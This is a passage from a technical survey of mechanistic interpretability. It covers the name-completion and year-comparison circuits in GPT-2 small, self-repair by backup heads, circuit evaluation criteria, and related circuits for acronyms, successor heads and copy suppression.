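Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the indirect object's name. In this formula, position counts for more than twice as much as the name. The formula's average error is 7% of the baseline. Inverting both signals, by changing the output of only four heads, makes the model prefer "John" almost as strongly as it originally preferred "Mary".

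This helps show whether the last position receives the fact that John is a repeated name or just the name "John", which patching the residual stream layer by layer had left open. Most of the effect comes from a pointer to the place where the name first occurred. The pointer may encode a distance instead of an absolute position. When Wang and colleagues patched in S-inhibition outputs from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two mentions, the logit difference changed only from 3.56 to 3.57. They still described the exact content of the signal as an open question.

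### Where the position signal comes from

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so information about the location of the first "John" must already be stored there. Wang and colleagues looked for its source by patching paths into the S-inhibition heads' value inputs at that position, and found that four heads had a large effect.

Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first. Wang and colleagues called them duplicate-token heads. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to "went", the token after the first "John", which is the attention pattern of an induction head. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads, so Wang and colleagues looked for these by patching paths into the keys of 5.5 and 6.9 at "went". They found two candidates, 2.2 and 4.11.

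To see whether these heads behave the same way outside the task, Wang and colleagues ran the model on 100 random tokens repeated once:

- Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token.
- Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after that copy. They were also among the 20 heads that contributed most to predicting the next token.
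- Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads did.

Another patching experiment showed that the duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position signal and almost none of the token signal. Replacing their outputs with those from sentences that altered the position signal reproduced at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Using sentences that changed the repeated name but kept its position reproduced less than 8%. The S-inhibition heads can presumably get the name directly from the second "John", since they attend to it.

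Three more heads affect the S-inhibition heads through their keys. Head 0.10 resembles a duplicate-token head, and 5.8 and 5.9 resemble induction heads. Wang and colleagues called them "fuzzy" because their attention is more spread out. Head 0.10 didn't stand out on random tokens. On web text, it mostly attends to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it also attends to the earlier mention. They suggested that all three heads strengthen the position signal.

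The evidence for these early heads is weaker than the evidence for the name movers. Wang and colleagues didn't check from the weights whether the duplicate-token heads match identical tokens and copy position information. They also didn't explain how an induction head, which normally helps predict the next token, provides a position signal here.

### The example sentence, step by step

The table follows the example sentence through the circuit, including the backup heads discussed below.

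| Class | Heads | Active at | Attend mainly to | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal that "John" is repeated and where it first occurred |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | Provide the same signal by another route |
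| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Second "John" | Bring the name and position signals to the last token |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Varies | Mostly copy names, with more effect once the name movers are gone |

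The order of the heads fits the earlier observations of the residual stream. The S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, where the deciding information moves to the last token. Two of the three name movers are in layer 9, where the right name gains most of its lead.

The circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144. Wang and colleagues reported 1.1% because they counted each head separately at every token position and included a head only at the positions where it has a role in the circuit.

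### Backup heads and self-repair

Several heads in each class do similar work, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated the three known ones together, which lowered the logit difference by only 5%, and repeated the path patching to the logits. Heads that had made small contributions now made the largest ones. The negative name movers pushed less strongly against "Mary", and one of them, head 10.7, began to push towards it.

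Wang and colleagues selected eight of the newly important heads that belonged to no other class, using a 2% threshold they called arbitrary, and named them backup name movers. Four of them resemble ordinary name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, 11.2 favours the subject, and 9.7 attends to the second mention of the subject. Ablating the name movers can't change the outputs of two of the eight, 9.0 and 9.7, because they are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and the layer before the third, 10.0.

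Researchers now call this kind of compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues suggested that it came from dropout, a training method that disables random parts of the network so that the rest learns to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They ablated whole attention layers on 1,209 factual prompts. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of its contribution to the logit. Another attention layer contributed more, and late MLPs that usually lower the top answer's logit lowered it less.

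McGrath and colleagues showed that self-repair can arise without dropout. They concluded that this disproved the dropout explanation, but dropout could still make self-repair stronger in GPT-2 small. They conjectured that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favour models that can keep working without it. They called this "natural dropout".

McDougall and colleagues studied self-repair in the name-completion circuit. They ablated the name movers and measured how much each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference changed. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total repair. These heads suppress a name that earlier heads are promoting, so without the name movers they have less to suppress. The backup heads instead attend more to a name when the name movers stop copying it. The researchers couldn't identify the signal that controls the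 backup heads. They removed the direction in the name movers' output that raises the correct name's logit, and this had little effect on most backup heads, so the signal must lie mainly in other directions.

Self-repair is much less tidy on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several families of models and compared the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's own direct contribution:

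$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect} .$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found such compensation for many late heads, but it was usually partial and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the logit rose after the ablation.

Part of the repair came from the final normalisation step and required no response from any other component. Ablating a head often shortens the residual stream vector, so the normalisation step divides by a smaller number and amplifies all the remaining contributions. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, but they considered the figure rough because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average. Small groups of MLP neurons also contributed by suppressing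 the answer less than they did before the ablation.

They also found that the backup name movers copy names on general text when nothing has been ablated. "Backup" therefore describes their role on this task, where earlier heads usually copy the name first. Rushing and Nanda suggested that many heads can copy a name when one is needed, and that the first to do so signals to later heads that the name has been copied. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads started copying names. But they also noted that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired in this way, which is evidence against this as a general explanation.

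Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair isn't a reaction to damage at all. An ablation shows a model in only two states, with and without a component, so it can't distinguish a backup that switches on from a head that always responds in proportion to its input. Ahmad and colleagues instead changed the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9 gradually. They used pairs of sentences in which the two names exchange roles, and moved the heads' outputs from their original values ($\lambda = 1$) through the midpoint ($\lambda = 0$) to their values on the partner sentence ($\lambda = -1$). They then fitted a straight line to the contribution of each later head $r$:

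$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda .$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the head contributes more to the right answer as the name movers' signal weakens. A line fit the results for seven of the ten circuit heads in layers 10 and 11, and all seven slopes were negative. The slope of head 10.7 was −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest. The third name mover, 10.0, also had a negative slope, so it acts partly as a backup for the other two.

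This agrees well with the earlier finding that head 10.7 suppresses what the name movers promote. The evidence is weaker for the backup heads, whose slopes are small. The measurements also don't rule out other smooth curves. Two of the seven heads no longer met the criteria when Ahmad and colleagues left out the unmodified run.

A search that ablates one head at a time can miss the backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of ablating each head, first in the normal model and then with the three name movers already removed, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. A documented backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads first didn't reveal the backups, even when those sets did similar damage. The 94% mostly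 measures agreement with Wang and colleagues, who had chosen their backup heads by a similar procedure. But Gong and colleagues also found, without relying on those labels, that the model's preference for the right name fell sharply when they removed the name movers and prevented the heads they had found from responding.

### Three criteria for a circuit

To check whether the 26 heads were the right ones, Wang and colleagues isolated a circuit $C$ by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over the three-name sentences. They wrote $F(C)$ for the mean logit difference after this replacement, and $F(M)$ for the mean logit difference of the full model $M$.

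Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| \text{ should be small.}$$

The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the performance.

As with the majority vote described earlier, a circuit can pass this test and still leave out part of the mechanism. If either of two identical chains of heads can produce the answer, a circuit with just one of them is perfectly faithful. But if we remove that chain from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still works. Completeness therefore requires the two to stay similar when the same heads $K$ are removed from both:

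$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ should be small for every } K \subseteq C .$$

The 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets $K$, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and found small gaps. They then searched for sets with large gaps by building $K$ one head at a time, choosing from a random sample the head that increased the gap most. The largest gap they found was 3.09, or 87% of the full model's original logit difference.

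So the circuit is incomplete, but the failures don't show what is missing. One of the sets consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and the others were similarly mixed. Some of the gap may come from unlisted backup heads. When Gong and colleagues added the heads from their ranking to a circuit that lacked its backups, incompleteness fell from 0.47 to 0.24.

Minimality checks for heads that the circuit doesn't need. For every head $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other heads such that removing $v$ as well makes a clear difference:

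$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ should be large for some } K .$$

The set $K$ is necessary because heads in the same class can compensate for each other's removal. With all four S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit's logit difference was 0.24. Leaving 8.10 in place raised it to 1.01, while leaving 7.3 in place raised it only to 0.43. Every head in the circuit changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference for some choice of $K$. This threshold is low, and heads 9.0 and 11.9 barely met it, each changing the logit difference by 0.04 after all the name movers and negative heads had been removed.

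Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative heads or the three fuzzy heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than that of the full circuit, probably because the omissions cancel out: removing negative heads raises the logit difference and removing backup heads lowers it. Faithfulness alone would therefore favor the circuit that is missing half the heads. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads was enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete, although the targeted search found similarly large completeness gaps in both circuits.

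### Misleading sentences and missing parts

If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%, and the mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. When the added sentence was about John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone wasn't the cause.

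This prediction was a modest success. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit. The model also still chose "Mary" in about three quarters of cases, although the procedure of crossing out repeated names would leave no name to choose. The S-inhibition heads attend to both the second "Mary" and the second "John" in these sentences, and Wang and colleagues didn't study how that affects the answer.

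The largest gap in the account is the MLPs. Wang and colleagues left all of them running in every test of the circuit, so the 87% is the performance of 26 heads and all 12 MLPs. Ablating the MLPs one at a time had little effect except in layer 0, where it reversed the model's preference. But ablating all the others together also reversed it, with a logit difference of −1.1. The later MLPs therefore matter collectively, and the circuit doesn't explain what they contribute. It also doesn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

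In a preliminary study of GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found that only a few heads directly affect the logits. Some of those heads don't attend to either name, so the larger model may use a more complicated method to choose between the names.

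## The circuit for comparing years in GPT-2 small

The largest gap in the account of name completion was the role of the MLPs. Their role is clearer in the circuit that Hanna and colleagues traced for comparing years, also in GPT-2 small. Attention heads bring the start year to the end of the sentence, and four late MLPs then do most of the comparison, raising the probability of later years.

### The task

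The prompts follow the template "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX". In the earlier example, the war began in 1732, so the next number should be above 32. Hanna and colleagues filled the template with 120 nouns for things that can last, such as "war", "dynasty" and "pilgrimage".

GPT-2's tokeniser limited the years Hanna and colleagues could use. It keeps frequent strings whole and splits rarer ones, so 1700 is one token while 1732 becomes "17" and "32". In ordinary text, the token "17" is therefore never followed by "00", and a low probability for "00" would not indicate how well the model handles numbers. For this reason, they excluded every single-token year. They also excluded the lowest and highest remaining year of each century, so that every prompt had at least one right and one wrong answer. This left 768 start years between 1000 and 1899.

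They used two measures. With $s$ for the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ for the probability of the two-digit number $y$,

$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y>s} p_y - \sum_{y\le s} p_y , \qquad \text{cutoff sharpness} = p_{s+1} - p_{s-1} .$$

Probability difference and cutoff sharpness both range from −1 to 1. Cutoff sharpness is used to detect models that ignore the start year. A model that always answered "99" would have a perfect probability difference but a cutoff sharpness near zero.

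On 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average probability difference of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%. The probabilities it gave to later years dropped again 15 to 20 years after the start year, which probably reflects how long wars and dynasties last in the training text.

### Tracing the circuit

To corrupt a prompt, Hanna and colleagues changed the last two digits of the start year to "01". A component that normally makes years after 32 more likely then does the same for years after 01, many of which are too early, so the probability difference falls.

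They then ran path patching backwards from the logits, on a smaller set of 490 prompts. When a receiver affects the answer by several routes, they patched those routes together. For example, to find what feeds MLP 10, they patched each earlier component's paths through MLP 10 to the logits, both directly and via MLP 11.

| Receiver | Main sources |
|---|---|
| Logits | MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11; head 9.1 |
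| MLP 11 | MLPs 8, 9 and 10 |
| MLP 10 | MLPs 8 and 9 |
| MLP 9 | MLP 8; head 9.1 |
| MLP 8 | Heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11 |
| Value inputs of these seven heads | MLPs 0 to 3; heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 |

A conference poster by Hanna and colleagues adds an eighth head, 6.1.

At the last token, the heads attend to the two digits of the start year. An induction head would do the same here, because the final "17" occurred earlier in the sentence and "32" came after it. Two of the heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are induction heads in the name-completion circuit. The logit lens shows that the heads' outputs point towards the start year, so they move "32" to the last position without comparing it with anything. *Beyond Components* (2025) splits the query-key matrices of three of these heads into separate directions. Many directions produce head 9.1's attention to the start year, while only a few produce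 head 6.9's.

To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave the normal prompt to the paths in the circuit and the "01" prompt to everything else. The probability difference was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the original, and the cutoff was slightly sharper than in the full model. When they swapped the two prompts, the probability difference fell to −36.6%, so the model put more probability on wrong years than on right ones. The components outside the circuit couldn't compensate, even though they had the correct start year.

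In these tests the heads received only normal input, so the 72.7% covers the circuit only from the heads onwards. Hanna and colleagues later extended the circuit back to the tokens, and this longer version scored 71.5% (last row of the table). It still leaves out whatever feeds the heads' queries. Corrupting the queries and keys reduced the shorter circuit's performance by 15%, because the heads' attention to the start year varies with the year and is rather weak at "01".

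*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) checks four of these wiring claims with a different method, which ranks the components feeding each receiver by how much they contribute. Excluding layer 0, at least one of the named sources ranked in the top four for every claim, and MLP 8 was the largest contributor to MLP 9. This test is lenient because it scores each group of sources by its best member. Head 5.5 ranked second among the sources of MLP 8, but head 8.8 ranked 31st, and MLP 8 ranked 27th among the sources of MLP 11. The ranks also measure contribution, not whether the model needs an edge, so they support the overall circuit better than its individual edges. Researchers have since used the circuit to test automatic search methods and have rebuilt it from learned features.

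### How the MLPs compare two numbers

MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of the later years. According to the logit lens, MLP 11 raises only about the first 50 of them, which limits how long the event can last. MLP 8 works mainly through the other MLPs, while MLP 9 works both directly and indirectly. Corrupting MLP 9's direct path reduced performance by 28%, and corrupting its indirect paths reduced it by 32%. The comparison therefore builds up over several layers.

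Hanna and colleagues looked inside MLP 10 by patching the direct path of each of its 3,072 neurons. Most had almost no effect. Those that did have one each contribute in a very restricted way. If neuron $j$ has activation $a_j(s)$ on start year $s$ and writes the vector $w_j$, its contribution to the logit of year $y$ is

$$a_j(s)\,\left(w_j\cdot u_y\right),$$

where $u_y$ is the unembedding vector for $y$. The second factor doesn't depend on the start year. A new start year can make the neuron's contribution larger or smaller, but it can't move the point at which the scores begin to rise. That point has to be just after 32 on one prompt and just after 70 on another, so no single neuron can compute "greater than".

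Several neurons together can make the cutoff follow the start year. Suppose one neuron is active for start years above 30 and raises the scores of all years above 30, and another does the same at 60. For a start year of 40, only the first is active, and the scores step up at 30. For a start year of 70, both are active, and the highest scores begin after 60. Each additional neuron adds another step, so the cutoff follows the start year more closely.

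The real neurons in MLP 10 are less tidy. One always raises the logits of later years, another lowers the logits of all years when the start year is in the last ten or so of the century, and a third contributes nothing for start years between about 10 and 50. But the combined effects of the ten most important neurons give a rough version of "greater than", and those of the top 100 or 200 give a sharper one. Patching the ten as a group showed the same pattern as adding up their separate effects, so the pattern isn't an artefact of the logit lens.

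Hanna and colleagues looked for an internal number line that the MLPs might use. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They took one prompt for each of 97 start years and plotted the input to MLP 8 along the top two directions. The points lay along a curve in order of start year. The outputs of head 7.10 showed the same order, while those of head 7.8, which is outside the circuit, did not. Much of the order was already present in the embeddings of the number tokens.

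But removing these directions from the model hardly changed its performance. GPT-2 small may use them along with other information, but it doesn't depend on them alone. An ordered curve, even in the right place in the network, therefore doesn't by itself show that the model relies on it. The experiment also leaves open whether the MLPs use a general representation of size or something closer to a memorised table of answers for each start year. The poster places the circuit somewhere between generalisation and memorisation.

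### Where the circuit is reused and where it misfires

Hanna and colleagues tried the circuit on other prompts that end with the first two digits of a number. One had the form "The [noun] started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", and another gave the price range of a luxury good. GPT-2 small assigned higher probability to larger numbers on both, and the circuit recovered 98.4% and 96.4% of the model's performance.

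On the bare list "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17", the original circuit reached only 67.8% of the full model's probability difference. Adding MLP 7 and heads 6.1 and 7.11 raised this to 82.8%.

The model also uses the circuit when it shouldn't. On "The [noun] ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", the answer should be a smaller number, but GPT-2 small predicts larger ones. It makes the same mistake on "The [noun] lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7". Path patching showed that the model uses the circuit's components on both prompts, and corrupting them improved the answers.

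The circuit could have solved "17YY is smaller than 17", but the model always repeats YY instead. The model also fails on a decreasing sequence and on one that increases in steps of two. In all three cases, it relies on a different set of heads and MLPs from the circuit's.

These failures suggest that the circuit responds to the form of a range (a number, a repeated prefix and a gap to fill), and that words such as "ended" and "BC" do little to suppress it. "Continue with a later number" may describe the circuit better than "greater than". The results also don't establish a general ability to compare numbers, because every prompt kept the same two-digit answer format and Hanna and colleagues describe their comparison of circuits across tasks as mainly qualitative.

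### Numerical comparison in other models

DistilGPT-2 is a six-layer model trained to imitate GPT-2 small. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) found that it kept 87.7% of GPT-2's performance on the year task, but favored the wrong name more often than not on name completion. On the year task, the largest direct contributions come from layer 9 in GPT-2 and layer 4 in DistilGPT-2, where head 4.1 attends to almost the same tokens as GPT-2's head 9.1. They interpret this as the mechanism moving to fit into fewer layers. A simpler explanation may be that head 4.1 is an inherited copy of 9.1, since DistilGPT-2 began training with copies of every other layer of GPT-2. They also call 9.1 a comparison head, though in the original circuit it only carries the start year. They acknowledge that they didn't verify the full chain of components.

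Models from other families solve the same prompts with different parts. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested three models with about a billion active parameters each, all of which chose a later year 99.6% of the time. Xu ablated the five heads in each model that attend most selectively to the start year. Accuracy fell by 69 percentage points in Pythia 1B, by 5 in OLMoE and by less than 1 in OLMo 1B. The later years' lead in OLMo 1B still shrank by about 2 logits from 5, so the heads had an effect that wasn't visible in accuracy. Xu didn't ablate MLPs, so the experiment shows that the models differ in how much they depend on particular heads to fetch the start year, but not whether they differ in where they compare it.

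*Beyond Patching* (2026) reports five heads and a group of late MLP components in the smaller Pythia-160M, whereas in GPT-2 small it locates the comparison in two attention heads. The GPT-2 small finding is hard to reconcile with the path patching and neuron results above, in which the heads supply the year and the MLPs compare.

Pythia's developers released copies of the models from many points in training, so researchers can see when the start year becomes useful. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) replaces the early-layer vectors at the start year with those from a prompt with a different year. In fully trained models of three sizes, this lowered the probability difference by 0.67 to 0.74, as expected. After only 1,000 training steps, the same replacement raised it by 0.08 to 0.32, which means that information about the start year was pushing the models towards wrong answers at that stage.

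In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked six newer models to compare numbers directly, with questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" In Qwen2.5-3B, two heads in layer 24 had by far the largest patching effects, and pushing their outputs along one direction often flipped the answer. The other Qwen models also had one or two such heads. In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, no small group of heads stood out, and the yes and no cases were already separable some layers before the strongest heads.

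Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen heads create the "greater than" signal, because the vectors entering their layer don't yet separate the two answers. But they patched individual heads only at the last position, and the heads could be fetching a comparison made earlier in the prompt. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, found a comparison of that kind in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they asked for the larger of two numbers:

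1. A head in layer 14 copies the size of the first number to the position of the second.
2. The residual stream adds the two sizes along nearly perpendicular directions, so that together they form a plane.
3. Six neurons in the layer 14 MLP respond to limited regions of that plane, and some of them compare the numbers within a region.
4. Six neurons in the layer 15 MLP combine these local results into one signal for which number is larger.

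This resembles GPT-2's division of labour, in which heads move numbers and MLP neurons add up partial comparisons. The numbers lie on a curve in Qwen too, but patching a single straight direction was enough to change the answer, which the principal component experiment in GPT-2 couldn't show. Like many patching results, this is mainly evidence of sufficiency, and Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that the model needs these directions.

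Comparison also becomes less exact when the numbers have units. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. Accuracy fell sharply when the two lengths were close. For close pairs, the true difference in length explained only 2% of the variation in one Qwen model's preference, while two crude cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%.

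## Other circuits traced in GPT-2

The best-known circuits in GPT-2 are those for name completion and year comparison, but researchers have studied several other behaviours with the same tools. Most of this work is on GPT-2 small. Researchers used GPT-2 medium for one task because GPT-2 small performed poorly on it, and the most detailed study of heads that count upwards used Pythia-1.4B, a model from another family.

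| Behaviour | Model | Main parts | Main result | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-letter acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | Full performance with all other heads ablated | Every capital letter in the prompts is a separate token |
| Months and numbers in order | GPT-2 small | Heads 0.1, 4.4, 7.11, 9.1; MLP 9 | Circuits keep at least 80% of the logit difference | Roles inferred largely from attention patterns |
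| Next item in a sequence | Pythia-1.4B | Head 12.0 | Most important head on 64 of 64 numbered lists | Its features fail on days and letters |
| Suppressing repeated words | GPT-2 small | Head 10.7 | Account keeps 76.9% of the head's direct effect | Doesn't predict how strongly the head acts |
| Verb conjugation | GPT-2 small | 12 to 125 heads | Accuracy 0.65 against the model's 0.70 on the easiest prompts | MLPs left out; near chance on plurals |
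| Animate or inanimate noun | GPT-2 small | 1,342 edges | 86% faithfulness | Uneven on other prompts |
| Colour of a named object | GPT-2 medium | 25 heads shared with name completion | Redirecting four heads raises accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7% | The researcher must know the answer |

Mathwin, Corlouer and colleagues also proposed a circuit for gendered pronouns in GPT-2 small in 2023. They called it preliminary in their title.

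### Acronyms

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, studied prompts such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", which the model should continue with "WVZ". Earlier circuit studies had explained the prediction of a single token, but this task requires three consecutive tokens. The researchers built 800 prompts from random nouns so the model couldn't have memorised the acronyms. On average, the right letter's logit was 2.22 higher than the best wrong letter's, a gap that makes the right letter about nine times as probable as the wrong one.

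García-Carrasco and colleagues corrupted the prompts in three ways, by changing the word whose initial the model must predict, the words before it, or the letters already written. Changing the current word pointed to heads 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4, which they called letter movers because these heads attend from the last position to the word's capital letter and raise that letter's logit. Changing the earlier words had a smaller effect, which ran through head 5.8 and three heads that attend roughly to the previous token (1.0, 2.2 and 4.11). The model can get the same information more easily from the letters it has already written, and changing those letters had a larger effect than changing the earlier words.

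To test the circuit, they replaced the outputs of all the heads with their averages and then restored the eight heads one at a time. Restoring 8.11 alone raised the logit difference for the third letter from about −1 to 2. With all eight restored, performance was slightly better than the full model's. The weights also supported this account. GPT-2 has different tokens for a capital letter with a space before it and the same letter without one, and the letter movers' output-value circuits turn the first into the second. The pattern is faint in head 8.11 and becomes clear only when the four heads are added together.

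The model needs another way to find the right word for the first letter, because there are no earlier letters to show which word is next. Swapping the position vectors of the first and third words barely changed where head 8.11 attended. But heads also give some attention to the marker that opens the text, and generally give it less as more tokens come before a position. A later head could use this difference to tell how far along a word is. When García-Carrasco and colleagues swapped both the position vectors and these attention values between the two words, the model's average first prediction changed to the third word's initial.

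The idea that attention can encode position came from the docstring circuit, which Heimersheim and Janiak traced in 2023. A four-layer toy model without MLPs uses this circuit to predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. Researchers later used the circuit, along with those from GPT-2, to test methods that search for circuits automatically.

The prompts make the acronym task easier than it usually is. They use only nouns that GPT-2's tokenizer splits right after the capital letter, which left 381 of 6,775 common nouns. Many ordinary words are single tokens with no separate initial to copy, and the circuit doesn't explain how GPT-2 finds their first letter.

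### Months, days and numbers

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, looked for circuits that continue a sequence of numerals, number words or months. They put the sequence inside ordinary sentences. In one template, each sentence gives a person's birth month, and the last one stops just before the month. To make the corrupted prompts, they replaced the sequence with random items of the same type, such as "8 1 4" for "1 2 3". They then went through the heads and MLPs repeatedly, ablating one at a time and leaving it out if performance stayed above 80% of the full model's.

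The three circuits share several components. The table shows how much performance fell when Lan and colleagues removed one head from each circuit.

| Head | Numerals | Number words | Months | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 79% | 52% | None given in the main account |
| 4.4 | 33% | 34% | 73% | Detects neighbouring items that are in order |
| 7.11 | 42% | 45% | 45% | Passes this information to the last token |
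| 9.1 | 35% | 28% | 43% | Attends to the latest item and promotes the next |

Head 1.5 also mattered for numerals and number words. It seems to detect items of the same kind in any order. To compare it with head 4.4, Lan and colleagues wrote prompts in which the months were in order and the numerals weren't. In head 1.5, months attended to months and numerals to numerals, while in head 4.4 only the months attended to each other.

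Removing MLP 9 lowered performance by more than 90%, and the logit lens usually showed the right answer only after that MLP. Lan and colleagues concluded that MLP 9 is mainly responsible for finding the next item, while head 9.1 may add to its answer or act as a backup. This resembles the year-comparison circuit, in which head 9.1 retrieves the start year and MLP 9 is one of the MLPs that raise the probability of later years. However, the evidence for the heads' roles comes mainly from attention patterns, and Lan and colleagues found that several slightly different circuits performed about equally well.

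Head 9.1 belongs to a type that Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found in many models at about the same time. They tested heads through the matrix

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E),$$

where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, $W_{OV}$ the head's output-value circuit and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. Like the copying test for name movers, this gives the logits a head would add if it attended only to one token. For "Monday", the head passes if "Tuesday" scores higher than any other day. A successor head is one that passes for more than half the tokens in eight kinds of sequence, including days, months, numbers and letters. Gould and colleagues found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, but not in every model. GPT-2 large, for example, had none.

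*Successor Heads* examines head 12.0 of Pythia-1.4B in detail, using a sparse autoencoder trained on the output of the first MLP. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features. The features that mattered most for counting tended to follow a number's last digit. One was active for 2, 32 and 172, and seemed to be present in "February" and "second" too. Adding and subtracting these features could change the head's answer. For example, subtracting the feature for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and adding the one for 7 makes the head promote "eighth" instead of "sixth".

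Such edits worked in 53% of cases for months and 89% for the numbers 20 to 29, counting only edits to a higher digit. Edits to a lower digit usually failed, because the head favours items after the correct one over items before it. The features don't account for this bias, and they didn't work at all for days or letters, although the head can increment both.

Gould and colleagues also examined the head on ordinary text, where it was the most important head for the right answer in all 64 numbered lists they collected. But only 38% of the head's total benefit to the model's predictions came from counting. It also helped to complete acronyms, copied earlier words and promoted items further along a sequence. In GPT-2 small, different heads seem to handle counting and completing acronyms, since head 9.1 isn't one of the letter movers.

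### Copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues started from a single head, 10.7 in GPT-2 small, rather than from a task like the studies above. They tried to explain what the head does on all kinds of text. In name completion it is a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the right answer. On ordinary text this kind of behaviour often helps. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

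The head's weights support this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to the token leads the head to suppress that same token, ranking it among the ten most suppressed. McDougall and colleagues also tested which tokens the head attends to, using the direction that predicts a token as the query. In 95.7% of cases, the best-matching key in the vocabulary belonged to that same token.

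They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position, they kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting at that point. From each of these outputs, they kept only the part that lowers the attended token's own logit. They scored the result as

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{restricted}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}},$$

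where $D$ is the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions move from the original ones. $D_{\text{ablated}}$ is the value when the head's direct effect is replaced by its mean. The restricted head kept 76.9% of the effect. Restricting only what the head writes kept 81.1%, and restricting only where it looks kept 95.2%.

This evidence is unusually broad for one component, because the test text wasn't limited to a template. But the restricted head still used the original attention weights on the tokens it kept, so the 76.9% figure isn't a test of whether the account predicts how strongly the head attends. When McDougall and colleagues also limited the head's queries to the directions that predict particular tokens, they recovered less of its effect.

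Copy suppression explains the negative heads' share of the self-repair in name completion. It also lets one negative head compensate for the other. Ablating head 10.7 leaves the unwanted word more probable, so head 11.10 suppresses it more. Ablating head 10.7 alone therefore underestimates its effect.

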